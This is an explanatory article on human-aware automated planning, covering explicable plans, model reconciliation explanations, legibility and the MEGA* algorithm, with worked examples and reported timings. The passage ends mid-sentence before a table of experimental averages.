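# Planning that takes explanation into account, and what it costs to compute

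## Why a sensible plan can puzzle the person watching

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions ahead of time. Given a description of a situation, a goal and the actions an agent can take, a planner works out a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The agent may be a robot, or a program that proposes a course of action for someone to approve. Planners traditionally judge a plan only by the agent's own description of the task, in which the plan has to work and should be efficient. Human-aware planning also considers the observer, a person who watches the agent or approves its plan and judges it by her own understanding of what the agent is doing. If that understanding is outdated or wrong, even the best plan available can look wasteful, unsafe or impossible to her.

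An agent can reduce the observer's confusion while it is still choosing its plan, if it has some record of what she expects. It can choose behaviour she will recognise, correct her understanding of the situation, or do some of both. Choosing among these options is itself a planning problem that takes computation to solve.

Much of the research since about 2015 comes from the Yochan Lab, Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, and its collaborators. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2022) cover this work in their book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, and trace their interest to an earlier project on human-AI teaming funded by the US Office of Naval Research. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) combined the group's separate lines of work into one formulation. A conference version followed (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues,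 2020), and then an article on the same subject in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, *Planning with mental models* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2024).

### Planning problems and plans

The group works mostly with classical planning, the simplest setting in the field, where every action has one known outcome and the agent's model fully specifies the starting situation. A classical planning problem has five parts, M = ⟨F, A, I, G, C⟩.

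F is a set of fluents, which are statements that are either true or false, such as "the door is open". A state is a list of the fluents that are true at some moment, and any fluent not on the list is false. I is the initial state. G, the goal, lists only the fluents that must be true at the end, so any state that contains all of them achieves the goal. A is the set of actions. Each action has preconditions (fluents that must be true before the agent can take it), add effects (fluents it makes true) and delete effects (fluents it makes false). C gives each action a cost above zero.

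Suppose a robot stands in a hall and has to reach a ward. The door between them is shut, and there is a long way round. Three actions are enough to describe this:

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open door | in hall | door open | nothing | 2 |
| Go through door | in hall, door open | in ward | in hall | 1 |
| Go round | in hall | in ward | in hall | 5 |

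A valid plan is a sequence of actions that the agent can carry out from the initial state and that ends in a state satisfying the goal. "Go through door" alone is not valid here because the door is shut. "Open door, go through door" is valid and costs 3, and "go round" is valid and costs 5. "Open door, go round" is also valid, at a cost of 7, because a valid plan can include pointless steps. An optimal plan is a valid plan with the lowest cost, which in this example is "open door, go through door".

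### How a planner searches

A planner can treat states as points on a map and actions as roads between them, then look for a route from the initial state to a goal state. With n fluents there are up to 2ⁿ states, which means eight in the example and over a billion with thirty fluents. The planner therefore needs a way to decide where to look first, so it uses a heuristic h, which estimates the remaining cost of reaching a goal from a given state.

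The standard method is the algorithm A\*, which Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, introduced. For every state n that the search has reached, A\* computes

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the cost of the cheapest route to n found so far. The algorithm picks the waiting state with the smallest f. If that state satisfies the goal, A\* stops; otherwise it generates the states that one more action can reach, gives each its own f, and picks again. The guarantee is that if h never exceeds the true remaining cost, the route A\* returns is the cheapest there is. Planners call such a heuristic admissible. On a road map, the straight-line distance to the destination is admissible, because no road is shorter than a straight line.

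The robot in the hall shows why the condition matters. With a perfect heuristic, the state after opening the door has f = 2 + 1 = 3 and the state after going round has f = 5 + 0 = 5. A\* expands the open-door state first and finds the plan that costs 3. If the heuristic instead overestimates the remaining cost from the open door as 4, that state has f = 2 + 4 = 6. A\* then selects the state with f = 5 first and, because it satisfies the goal, stops with the more expensive plan.

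Hart, Nilsson and Raphael also proved that if the estimates at neighbouring states agree with one another in a certain sense, which they call consistency, no algorithm with the same guarantee and no better information examines fewer states than A\*, apart from ties. They added that examining fewer states does not always mean less computing, since working out h also takes time. Someone who can accept a slightly worse route, they noted, may use a larger estimate, which loses the guarantee but often finishes sooner. Roboticists frequently make that choice. According to *Contextual Graph Representations for Task-Driven 3D Perception and Planning* (2026), the usual concern in robotics is finding a reasonable plan with little computation, rather than doing a computationally heavy search for the optimal one.

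A planning problem has no straight-line distance to use as a heuristic, so the planner has to build one from the action definitions. *The Metric-FF Planning System* (2011) describes a common way of doing this, which is to drop all the delete effects and solve the easier problem that remains. There, a robot that has gone into the ward is still in the hall as well. Every plan for the real problem also solves the easier one, so the lowest cost of solving the easier problem is never more than the lowest cost of solving the real one, which makes it an admissible estimate. Finding that lowest-cost solution exactly is slow, so planners approximate it, and not every approximation is admissible. Of the approximations that *Learning Domain-Independent Planning Heuristics with Hypergraph Networks* (2019) uses as baselines, h^max is admissible and h^add is not. Anybody who can write a problem down as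 fluents and actions gets a usable heuristic without having to supply advice about the particular task, and this is a large part of the appeal of rewriting other problems in that form.

### Two models of one task

When somebody is watching a robot, there are two planning problems. The robot plans with its own model, M_R = ⟨F, A_R, I_R, G_R, C⟩. The observer judges the plan by the model she believes the robot is using, M_H = ⟨F, A_H, I_H, G_H, C⟩, which the literature also calls her mental model. M_H describes the robot as she sees it, not what she can do herself. The group has a separate model for her abilities, which matters when a person and a robot share the work but not when the person only watches.

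Sreedharan and colleagues let the models differ in the initial state, the preconditions and effects of actions, and the goal. A model difference is an item of one of these kinds that appears in only one model, and m is the number of differences. For simplicity, they assume that action costs are the same in both models, though the notation in the group's book allows them to differ.

The door example can illustrate each kind of difference. If the observer thinks the door is already open, she expects the robot to walk straight through, and its opening movement looks like a wasted step. If she thinks that opening the door takes a key, which the robot does not have, the robot's plan fails at the first action in her model, and the long way round is the only plan left. If she thinks the robot also has orders to leave the door open, she would think a robot that went round had left part of its job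 undone. Whether a difference matters depends on the plan. This last misunderstanding does not make the robot's optimal plan look wrong to her, because that plan opens the door anyway.

M_H is an estimate, because the agent has no access to the observer's mind. In *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati distinguish the person's actual model of the robot from the robot's approximation of it, but use a single symbol for both because the approximation is all the robot has. The method doesn't require people to think in fluents and delete effects. M_H serves well if the plans that are valid or low-cost in it are roughly the plans the person would find possible or sensible. The group's book calls it a model of "expectation" and notes that the robot may be unable to carry out what it describes.

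The agent's model, M_R, can be wrong as well. In the literature, "true" corrections to the observer are those that are true according to M_R. Chakraborti and colleagues say that a robot can base its explanations only on what it believes to be true.

### The rescue map

Sreedharan and colleagues use a search-and-rescue mission as their example throughout their 2019 paper. A robot moves through a damaged building while a commander monitors it from outside. Both start with the map of the building from before the disaster. The robot then finds changes that the commander cannot see, and their maps no longer match. The robot could report every change, but Chakraborti and colleagues, who use the same kind of mission, point out that this could overload a commander who also has to run the rest of the operation.

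The robot is at waypoint P1 and has to reach P17. The maps compare as follows:

| Part of the building | Robot's model (M_R) | Commander's model (M_H) |
|---|---|---|
| Path P2–P3 | clear | blocked by fire |
| Path P16–P17 | blocked | clear |
| Door at P8 | unlocked | locked |
| Passage P5–P6 | rubble, which the robot can clear at a high cost | the same |

There are three model differences here, all in the initial state, so m = 3. (The robot can open the door at P8 only if it is unlocked. The caption in the paper has this the wrong way round, but a later plan in the same paper has the robot opening that very door.)

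The commander expects the robot to go via P7 and follow that corridor to P15, then continue to P16 and P17. The robot's optimal plan is P1–P2–P3–P4–P11–P13–P14–P18–P17. So the robot's first move, towards P2, looks wrong to her, and the next one would take it into a fire.

The robot cannot follow the route she expects, because the last stretch is impassable. The closest alternative is to clear the rubble in the passage between P5 and P6 and go through, a route that is possible on both maps but optimal on neither. The robot can also keep to its own optimal plan and explain it by telling her that P2–P3 is clear and P16–P17 is blocked. A third option is to combine the two by going through the rubble and telling her only that P16–P17 is blocked. She would still believe in the fire at P2–P3 and the locked door, so the rubble passage would be the best route left on her updated map. Which option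 is best depends on how much effort it takes to clear rubble compared with sending a message.

### A plan that works and a plan that is best

In the mixed option, the robot's plan was already possible on the commander's map before any message went out. The message instead explained why the robot was not taking the more efficient route through P16. A plan can make sense to an observer by two standards, which are easy to confuse.

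The weaker standard requires the plan to be valid in M_H after the agent's corrections, and the stronger one requires it to be optimal there. Suppose the robot follows its own route and sends only the correction about P2–P3. The commander can then trace the plan on her map from start to finish and see that it reaches the goal. She will still wonder why the robot chose it, because her map shows a better route through P16 and P17. The second correction removes that route and makes the robot's plan the best one on her map.

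Chakraborti and colleagues defend the stronger standard with findings from psychology. Explanations are typically contrastive, meaning that a person who asks "why this plan?" has alternatives in mind and wants to know why the agent didn't choose them. If she names one, the agent only has to show that its plan is better. If she names none, Chakraborti and colleagues take her to be asking about every alternative, so the agent has to show that its plan is optimal.

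That seems a fair account of a commander with a small map, who can see at a glance which route is shortest. It is less realistic for a large task, where a person may be unable to work out the best plan even from a perfectly accurate model. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that a plan can confuse a person because her facts are wrong or missing, or because she can infer only so much from the facts she has, and that corrections to the model mostly address wrong and missing facts.

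The two standards also require very different amounts of computation. To check that a given plan works in the observer's model, the agent runs through it once and sees whether it reaches the goal. To check that the plan is the best available, the agent has to rule out every better plan in that model, including plans nobody has proposed, and in general this means solving a second planning problem. Much of the dispute about how much computation it takes to plan for an observer comes from this difference. When Sreedharan and colleagues state that finding a solution is "no harder than identifying valid plans for classical planning problems", by a solution they mean a plan that works in both the agent's model and the observer's corrected model. The theorem does not require that the observer would also find the plan the best one.

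## Two separate remedies: behaving as expected and explaining afterwards

Researchers first treated the two ways of dealing with a puzzled observer as separate problems. In explicable planning, the agent looks for a plan that makes sense in the observer's model and leaves that model unchanged. In model reconciliation, the agent keeps its own best plan and corrects the observer's model until the plan makes sense. Both aim at the stronger of the two standards, which requires the plan to be the best one in the observer's model, or close to it.

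### Plans that the observer would expect

C(π, M) is the cost of a plan π in a model M, which is infinite if π is not valid in M, and C\*(M) is the cost of an optimal plan in M. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) requires an explicable plan π to be valid in M_R and to satisfy C(π, M_H) ≈ C\*(M_H).

The agent's own costs matter too, so an explicable planner usually minimises a sum,

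C(π, M_R) + α · dist(π, π_H),

where π_H is the plan the observer expects and α sets how much extra cost the agent will accept for the sake of looking normal. The simplest distance is the cost gap C(π, M_H) − C\*(M_H).

In the hall example, suppose the observer thinks that opening the door takes a key. "Open door, go through door" costs the robot 3, but it is impossible in her model, so the gap is infinite. "Go round" costs 5 and is the best plan in her model, so the explicable robot goes round, at an extra cost of 2. If she thinks instead that the door is already open, she expects "go through door" at a cost of 1, which the robot cannot do. The gap is 2 for opening the door first and 4 for going round. Opening the door first is then both the robot's lowest-cost plan and its most explicable one, although it still looks slightly wasteful to her.

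### Learning what people find odd

Calculating a distance requires some knowledge of what the observer expects. In *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015) assumed that the agent has no model of those expectations and learned from people's reactions instead. They started from the idea that people interpret behaviour as tasks, for example seeing a series of arm movements as "picking up the cup". A person labels each action in a plan with the task it seems to serve, or leaves it blank if she cannot see its purpose. The plan's explicability is the share of its actions that get a label.

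In their example, a rover on a grid has to fill a storage area and observe two places, and each step can be labelled "collect", "store" or "observe". The rover picks up a resource and drives off in an unexpected direction, which the labeller can still explain as observing. When it then drives straight back, she leaves that step blank.

Zhang and colleagues trained a conditional random field to predict the labels for new plans. This statistical model labels the items of a sequence while taking neighbouring labels into account. An agent can use the predictions to choose among candidate plans or to guide the search itself. To guide the search, the planner completes the actions chosen so far with a rough plan that ignores delete effects, predicts labels for the whole sequence, and combines the resulting score with the usual estimate of remaining cost.

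In simulated rover problems, the predicted scores mostly fell between 50% and 150% of the true ones. Despite this loose fit, using them to choose a plan beat picking a candidate at random, though that is a weak baseline. Guiding the search with a related score, which measures how easily the observer can guess the next task, made plans at most 12% longer on average in any of six trials. People who watched videos of a real robot stacking blocks also found more of its actions sensible when its search was guided this way.

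Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, assumed more, namely that the agent has M_H in the form of a planning model. A designer can write one down where there is a recognised way of doing a job, as in a factory or a household. They took the observer's expected plans to be the optimal plans in M_H and compared the agent's plan with the nearest of them in three ways. The action distance compares the sets of actions A and B in the two plans:

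1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The causal link distance applies the same formula to causal links, in which one action makes a fluent true and the next action needs it. The state distance compares the two plans' states step by step and counts each extra step in the longer plan as a complete mismatch.

One of their examples shows why a single distance measure is not enough. A self-driving car changes lanes by edging left three times, and people expect it to switch on its indicator first. A car that edges left three times and then indicates has used the same set of actions, so the action distance between the two plans is 0. Only a measure that is sensitive to order can detect that the car indicated too late, which is what the passenger minds.

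People marked each action in a set of sample plans as explicable or not, and regression models learned to predict the resulting scores from the three distances. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, performed best. It accounted for 90% of the variation in scores for the car, with 159 labelled samples, and 75% for a delivery robot, with 40.

Guiding a search with such a score is harder than with a cost, because the score can fall as well as rise as a plan grows. For example, a car that turns left and parks has behaved sensibly, but its score drops if it then switches on the left indicator. The first complete plan that a greedy search finds may therefore not be the most explicable one. Kulkarni and colleagues' "reconciliation search" always continues from the partial plan with the best score, but it doesn't stop at the first solution. It goes through every loop-free plan under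 a cost limit, and the number of these plans can grow exponentially as the limit rises. In seven of 13 test problems with the car, the most explicable plan cost more than the optimal one.

### Legible and predictable plans

Explicability is easy to confuse with two other properties, legibility and predictability. A legible plan reveals the agent's goal early to an observer who does not know it. A predictable plan lets an observer who knows the goal work out the remaining steps from the first few. *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (2018) describes legibility as maximising the probability of the goal given the actions so far, and predictability as maximising the probability of the remaining actions given the actions so far and the goal.

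Suppose a robot on an open grid moves one square at a time. Room A is two squares left of it and two up, and room B is two squares right and two up. The robot is going to A, which takes at least four moves.

| First two moves | Shortest ways left of reaching A | Could it still be taking a shortest route to B? |
|---|---|---|
| left, left | 1 | no |
| left, up | 2 | no |
| up, left | 2 | no |
| up, up | 1 | yes |

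All four openings are explicable to an observer who expects a shortest route to A. Going left at once is legible, because no shortest route to B starts that way. "Up, up" is predictable to an observer who knows the goal is A, since only "left, left" can follow, but it does not help an observer who is unsure whether the goal is A or B. Plans can also be predictable without being explicable. Sreedharan and colleagues describe in their book a robot that takes a detour because its arm sticks out and might hit a wall. After the first move of the detour, an observer who does not know about the arm can easily foresee the rest but still sees no reason for the detour.

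The first work on legibility dealt with robot arm movements. Persiani and Hellström (c. 2021), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, compute legible plans for any problem written in the standard planning language, without a special planner. They model an observer who judges how efficient the agent's moves would be for each possible goal. For a goal g, the efficiency R is the lowest cost of any plan for g divided by the lowest cost of any plan for g that includes the moves seen so far. The probability of those moves given g is proportional to e^(R/τ), where a small τ describes an observer who draws strong conclusions from small inefficiencies.

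On the grid above, a first move to the left gives R = 4/4 = 1 for room A and R = 4/6 for room B, because a robot going to B would have to come back. With τ = 0.1 and no prior preference between the rooms, the observer is 97% sure of A after that move. A first move up gives R = 1 for both rooms, so she thinks each is 50% likely.

Persiani and Hellström find a legible plan by having an existing planner generate up to 200 different plans for the true goal. They score each plan by its average legibility over all its steps, minus a penalty for length, and keep the highest-scoring one. Over nine planning domains, with no length penalty, the chosen plans scored 1.54 times as high for legibility as the optimal plans and were 2.09 times as long. In BlocksWorld, a standard test domain about stacking blocks, they were about six times as long, because an agent can keep making its goal clearer by repeating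 itself. The heaviest penalty removed the extra length, but also nearly all of the gain in legibility (1.01 times). The observers were all simulated, so these tests cannot show whether people would read the plans as the formula predicts.

### When no plan suits both models

Relying on behaviour alone can fail, because there may be no plan that is valid in both M_R and M_H. If the observer thinks the door takes a key, and there is no long way round, the robot's only plan is one she considers impossible. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a robot waiter whose customers expect it to go between two tables, where it does not fit. They suggest adding two barriers to the room so that the customers expect the route the robot actually takes. Changing the room can be worthwhile where a robot repeats the same few jobs for years, but it does not help a robot in a collapsed building.

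The learned methods do not indicate when the observer thinks that the chosen plan cannot work. They measure how closely each plan resembles the expected one, and some plan is always closest, so the planner returns it. Persiani and Hellström avoid this problem by assuming that every plan the agent can make has exactly one valid counterpart in the observer's model.

In some settings, though, the agent can rely only on its behaviour. Kulkarni and colleagues mention missions where the robot cannot send an explanation, and others where a busy person could not take in a long one.

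### Correcting the observer's model

To let an agent correct a model piece by piece, Chakraborti and colleagues define a mapping Γ that turns a planning model into a set of features. The set has one feature for each fluent in the initial state, each fluent in the goal, and each precondition, add effect, delete effect and cost of each action. For the robot in the hall, Γ(M_R) includes "the robot is initially in the hall", "opening the door requires being in the hall" and "opening the door makes the door open". The differences between M_R and M_H are the features that appear in only one of the two sets, Γ(M_R) Δ Γ(M_H).

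Each correction either adds to the observer's model one feature that M_R has or deletes one that M_R lacks. The method allows no other changes, and Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without this restriction it would also produce convincing lies. If the two models differ in m features, there are 2ᵐ possible corrected models, ranging from M_H (no corrections) to M_R (all of them).

The model reconciliation problem starts with both models and a plan π\* that is optimal in M_R. An explanation is a set of corrections to the observer's model that narrows the gap, within that model, between the cost of π\* and the cost of the best plan. A complete explanation closes the gap, making π\* optimal in the corrected model.

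### Four explanations of one plan

Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate this with the Fetch, a mobile robot with one arm. It has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. The action "tuck" does both, and a separate action, "crouch", only lowers the torso. To carry a block across a room, the robot picks it up, tucks, moves and puts it down. The operator's model differs from the robot's in three features:

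- the arm rule: moving requires a tucked arm;
- the torso rule: moving requires a lowered torso;
- the tuck effect: tucking also lowers the torso.

She knows none of these, so she expects the robot to pick up the block, move, and put the block down. Three differences give only eight corrected models, few enough to write out in full. The table assumes that every action costs 1.

| Corrections the operator has received | Cost of the best plan in her model | How the robot's four-step plan looks to her |
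|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | works, with a wasted step |
| arm rule | 4 | best |
| torso rule | 4 | fails, as the torso is still up |
| tuck effect | 3 | works, with a wasted step |
| arm rule, torso rule | 5 | fails, as the torso is still up |
| arm rule, tuck effect | 4 | best |
| torso rule, tuck effect | 4 | best, level with crouching |
| all three | 4 | best |

A model patch explanation gives the operator every difference between the two models, which here means the last row. It takes almost no computation, and nothing the operator learns later can undermine it. But it can be long, because two models of a real task may differ in hundreds of places that don't affect the plan.

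A plan patch explanation gives only the differences in the actions that the plan uses. Here that again means all three differences, because the operator is wrong only about moving and tucking. The method is quick, but it can tell her things she doesn't need to know and still leave out something she does. If she also believed that the robot could throw the block across the room, the explanation would leave out throwing, and she would still wonder why the robot did not throw it.

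The minimally complete explanation is the arm rule alone. It gives a reason for the tucking and is enough to make the plan the best one in the operator's model. But if she later learns about the torso rule, her model becomes the one in the fifth row of the table, where the plan she had just accepted looks impossible.

A minimally monotonic explanation is the smallest one that stays valid after any further true correction. Chakraborti and colleagues' example is the torso rule with the tuck effect. The table shows that the arm rule with the tuck effect works equally well, so there can be more than one minimally monotonic explanation. Their example also leaves out the arm rule, so the smallest complete explanation need not be part of a minimally monotonic one.

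Someone who will work with the robot for months should probably get the lasting kind of explanation, while the shortest explanation may be better for someone who has to approve a single plan quickly. Most later work has focused on the shortest explanations.

### Searching for the smallest explanation

Finding a minimally complete explanation means finding the row with the fewest corrections in which the plan is best, preferably without filling in the whole table. Chakraborti and colleagues use A\* for this. Each node of the search is a whole planning model, the starting node is M_H, and each step makes one correction and adds 1 to the path length. The search stops at the first model in which π\* is optimal. Checking a model requires solving a planning problem in it, so examining a single node can be slow.

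In the Fetch case, the search starts with M_H and finds a three-step plan, which is shorter than the robot's four-step plan. It then generates the three models with one correction each. Correcting the torso rule fails the test, and so does correcting the tuck effect. Correcting the arm rule passes, so the search returns that correction. The search tries all single corrections before any pair, so the first explanation that passes is also the smallest possible.

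The heuristic narrows down which corrections to try. Suppose some plan π′ is better than π\* in the current model. Correcting an action that appears in neither plan doesn't affect either of them, so π′ is still better. Any explanation that builds on the current model must therefore correct at least one action in π\* or π′. Since the order of corrections does not matter, the search can make that correction next and leave the rest for later without missing the smallest explanation.

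Chakraborti and colleagues tested the search on a 12-core machine. They made the observers' models by randomly deleting preconditions and effects from the agent's model. In four BlocksWorld problems with ten differences between the models, the heuristic cut the search time from 35–178 seconds to 12–127 seconds. It made little difference in Rover and Logistics, two other standard domains. The explanations in BlocksWorld and Rover corrected only one to three of the ten differences, which is the main argument for searching instead of giving the observer every correction.

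They also measured how the time grows with the number of differences. These are the times in seconds for four BlocksWorld problems:

| Problem | 3 differences | 5 differences | 7 differences | 10 differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.2 | 6.0 | 7.3 | 48.4 |
| Second | 18.2 | 109.4 | 600.1 | 6,849.9 |
| Third | 4.7 | 15.4 | 23.3 | 264.2 |
| Fourth | 18.5 | 110.2 | 606.8 | 6,803.6 |

Nearly two hours to explain one plan with ten differences is too slow for a robot that has somebody waiting. The number of differences is also evidently a poor guide to how long a particular case will take. With ten differences, one problem took 48 seconds and another took 140 times as long, while the earlier test, also with ten differences, never took more than about two minutes.

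Minimally monotonic explanations usually took even longer. The search for them starts from M_R and removes true features to find the largest set the operator can do without. Once a set of omissions makes π\* look worse than some other plan, the search can skip every larger set that contains it. This cut the number of models to examine in BlocksWorld from 1,024 to between 32 and 128. The search still took 5 to 18 minutes there, and 34 to 63 minutes in Rover.

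Checking whether the plan is optimal takes most of the time, so Chakraborti and colleagues tried replacing that check with faster ones. The plan must work in the candidate model, its cost must have fallen there (or the plan the observer expected must have become impossible), and each of its actions must contribute to the result. A plan can pass all these checks without being optimal. The shortcut saved little time in BlocksWorld and Rover. In two Logistics problems, it took a little over a third as long, but returned three corrections where a complete explanation needs five.

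### Finding the explanation by logic

*On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh, 2021) replaces the search through models with logical deduction. Each planning model becomes a list of logical statements about what is true at each time step, giving the agent and the observer a knowledge base each. All actions are weighted equally, so a plan of n steps is optimal if no shorter plan exists. The agent's knowledge base implies that the goal cannot be reached in fewer than n steps, but the observer's does not. The task is to find the smallest set of the agent's statements that, when added to the observer's knowledge base, makes it imply the same.

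For example, suppose a robot takes the long way to a site, and the observer sees two shorter routes. One crosses a bridge that is closed. The other goes through a tunnel that is flooded at both the north and south ends.

1. The algorithm begins with an empty explanation and asks a logic solver whether a shorter plan is still possible. The solver finds the bridge route. The only fact that rules it out is that the bridge is closed, so every explanation must contain that fact.
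2. The algorithm tries "the bridge is closed" as the explanation. The solver now finds the tunnel route. Either flood would rule this out, so every explanation must contain "the north end is flooded" or "the south end is flooded".
3. The algorithm looks for the smallest set that has at least one member in common with each of the requirements collected so far, which mathematicians call a minimum hitting set. "The bridge is closed" and "the north end is flooded" will do. The solver finds no shorter plan, and the algorithm stops.

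The result must be the smallest explanation, because every explanation has to meet all the requirements and no smaller set does. The advantage over the A\* search is that a shorter plan from the solver eliminates every combination of corrections that fails to rule that plan out, whereas A\* eliminates only one combination each time it rejects a model.

Vasileiou and colleagues ran both methods on the same laptop with a limit of 1,500 seconds. They created the observers' models by removing parts of the agent's model. The table gives the range of times in seconds over four problems in each domain.

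| Missing from every action in M_H | Domain | A\* search | Hitting sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| one precondition and one effect | BlocksWorld | 4.5–12 | 0.1–125 |
| | Logistics | 1–117 | 0.5–2 |
| | Rover | 1–141 | 0.5–3.5 |
| several preconditions and effects | BlocksWorld | over 1,500 | 0.2–136.5 |
| | Logistics | over 1,500 | 0.5–2.5 |
| | Rover | over 1,500 | 1–4 |
| all preconditions | BlocksWorld | 129.5–273.5 | 0.2–145 |
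| | Logistics | 255–283 | 0.2–0.5 |
| | Rover | 300–356 | 2–5.5 |

In Logistics and Rover, the new method took seconds where A\* took minutes. The BlocksWorld results were less clear-cut, and on one problem the new method took 125 seconds while A\* took 9.5. When every action lacked only a precondition or only an effect, both methods generally finished within a few seconds, and A\* was sometimes faster. Vasileiou and colleagues could not compare the methods on three other kinds of missing knowledge because the published A\* program could not handle them.

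The logical method has two problems that faster solvers would not fix. The first is that it can fail to correct false beliefs. In logic, adding statements to a knowledge base can rule plans out but can never make an impossible plan possible, so an observer who wrongly believes that opening the door takes a key has to drop that belief before she can accept a plan without one. Vasileiou and colleagues first remove some of her beliefs if her knowledge base contradicts the agent's. This step can miss the belief about the key, because it contradicts nothing the agent knows as long as nobody opens the door. The A\* search can delete the false precondition directly, because the corrections that Γ defines include deletions. The timings don't measure this difference, because the researchers built their observers by taking things away, and none of them held an invented precondition.

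The other objection is that an agent cannot explain that a plan works separately from explaining that it is the best. Vasileiou and colleagues first check whether the plan works in the observer's model, then look for statements that rule out anything shorter. In the Fetch example, the robot's plan already works in the operator's model, so the first step changes nothing. Either the arm rule or the torso rule would then rule out her three-step plan. But adding the torso rule would make the robot's plan fail in her model, because she does not know that tucking lowers the torso. A method that looks only for reasons why nothing shorter exists could choose either rule, so it has to keep checking that the plan still works as it searches.

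### A plan that neither method finds

On the rescue map, model reconciliation finds the two corrections needed to explain the robot's optimal route. It treats the route as settled before working out how long the explanation will be, so it cannot find a slightly worse route that would have needed a shorter explanation.

An explicable planner has the opposite limitation because it cannot send messages. It would send the robot through the rubble without telling the commander, who might then send somebody else along the blocked path.

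Neither method can find the mixed option, in which the robot goes through the rubble and sends a single correction. To find it, a planner has to choose the route and the corrections together.

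## Searching over the observer's possible beliefs while planning

MEGA\* (Multi-model Explanation Generation Algorithm) was the first planner to choose a plan and its explanation together. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati introduced it in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (2017) and revised it for a conference paper, *Balancing Explicability and Explanations for Human-Aware Planning* (2019). The star comes from their short abstract, *Explicability versus Explanations in Human-Aware Planning* (2018); the name appears as MEGA in the two longer papers.

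One motivating example is a robot whose latest software update lets it perform complicated new manoeuvres. Using them all at once might alarm the person working with it, and explaining them all would take a long time. The robot could instead explain a few and do everything else the old way, even where that is slower. To decide which ones to explain, it has to compare many combinations of plan and explanation.

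### What counts as a solution

A solution is a plan π together with a set of corrections E. It has to meet three conditions:

- π is valid in M_R, so the agent can carry it out;
- π is optimal in the observer's model after the corrections, M_H + E;
- no other plan and set of corrections that meet these conditions have a lower score, where the score is

|E| + α · |C(π, M_R) − C\*(M_R)|.

|E| is the number of corrections. The other term is the extra cost of the plan compared with the agent's best one, multiplied by a weight α that the designer chooses. The weight works as an exchange rate: at α = 0.5, the agent will accept up to two units of extra cost to save one correction. The second condition is the stronger of the two standards for a plan that makes sense, so a solution never leaves the observer with a better plan in mind.

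Chakraborti and colleagues use the number of corrections to represent both how hard a message is to send (a robot in a collapsed building may have little bandwidth) and how hard it is to understand. This measure is rough, since one correction about an unfamiliar mechanism can be harder to follow than three about blocked corridors. They acknowledge that the score also leaves out the effort of judging an elaborate plan.

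In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues give a more general formula that adds a third cost, a penalty for whatever still looks odd to the observer after the explanation. MEGA\* handles the special case in which that penalty must be zero.

### How the search works

Like the earlier search for a fixed plan's explanation, MEGA\* searches through corrected versions of the observer's model, but it does not start with a plan. For each set of corrections, it computes the plan the observer would then expect, whether the agent could carry it out, and how much extra it would cost.

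1. The search starts with M_H and an empty explanation.
2. It takes the waiting model with the fewest corrections and finds the optimal plans in it.
3. It scores the model, using whichever of those plans costs the agent least. If this score is at least as good as the best so far, the search records the model as the new best.
4. If one of those plans is also optimal in M_R, the search stops and returns the best plan and explanation it has recorded.
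5. Otherwise it generates every model that is one correction away, by deleting one false feature or adding one missing feature, and goes back to step 2.

Suppose the robot in the hall can reach the ward through the door at a cost of 3 or go round at a cost of 5. The observer has three false beliefs. She thinks that opening the door takes a key, that a trolley is blocking the doorway, and that the robot could cross a courtyard at a cost of 4. In fact the courtyard is locked. There are eight possible corrected models:

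| Corrections she has received | Best plan in her model | Extra cost to the robot | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | courtyard (4) | impossible | none |
| key | courtyard (4) | impossible | none |
| trolley | courtyard (4) | impossible | none |
| courtyard | go round (5) | 2 | 1 + 2α |
| key, trolley | through the door (3) | 0 | 2 |
| key, courtyard | go round (5) | 2 | 2 + 2α |
| trolley, courtyard | go round (5) | 2 | 2 + 2α |
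| all three | through the door (3) | 0 | 3 |

The search examines M_H, then the three models with one correction, then the models with two corrections until it reaches "key, trolley". The best plan in that model is also the robot's own best plan, so the search stops. If α is below 0.5, it returns the long way round with one correction, that the courtyard is locked. If α is above 0.5, it returns the route through the door with two corrections.

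The search can safely stop there even though some models remain unexamined. The model where it stops has no extra cost, so its score equals its number of corrections. Every remaining model has at least as many corrections, and a model's score is never lower than its number of corrections, so none of them can score lower.

Because the plan is not fixed in advance, the explanation can also be shorter than a minimally complete one without making the agent's plan any worse. For example, a robot may have two equally good routes, one needing two corrections to explain and the other needing a single correction. MEGA\* finds the route with the shorter explanation, while a method that starts with a given route may have to explain the other one.

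### What α changes

At α = 0, the agent ignores extra cost and chooses the plan that needs the fewest corrections. Chakraborti and colleagues call this the most explicable plan, though it may still need some explanation. In the example above, the robot cannot do what the observer expects, so even at α = 0 it has to tell her about the courtyard. If two plans tie for the fewest corrections, they get the same score at α = 0 even if one costs more. A very small positive α would break the tie in favour of the lower-cost plan.

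When α is large, the agent keeps to its own best plan and gives the smallest explanation that any such plan allows. Setting α to m, the number of model differences, is always enough, because an explanation can never contain more than m corrections. (This assumes that any plan worse than the best costs at least one unit more, as it does when every action costs 1.)

The procedure doesn't use α to decide which model to examine next or when to stop, so one search works for every value of α. The agent can keep a list of the lowest-cost plan it found for each number of corrections and recalculate the scores whenever α changes. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that a robot might vary α with its situation, for example explaining more when it has a better connection. In the 2017 report, they also suggest learning α from the person's reactions.

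A Fetch robot showed the effect when it had to take a photograph in a damaged building. The commander expected it to use a passage that was now blocked. With a low α, the robot cleared rubble from another corridor, which was slow, and sent one correction about the blocked passage. With a higher α, it took a shortcut that the collapse had opened up and sent three corrections, one about the blocked passage and two about newly clear paths.

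The averages that Chakraborti and colleagues report for the maps in their experiment with people give a sense of the amounts involved:

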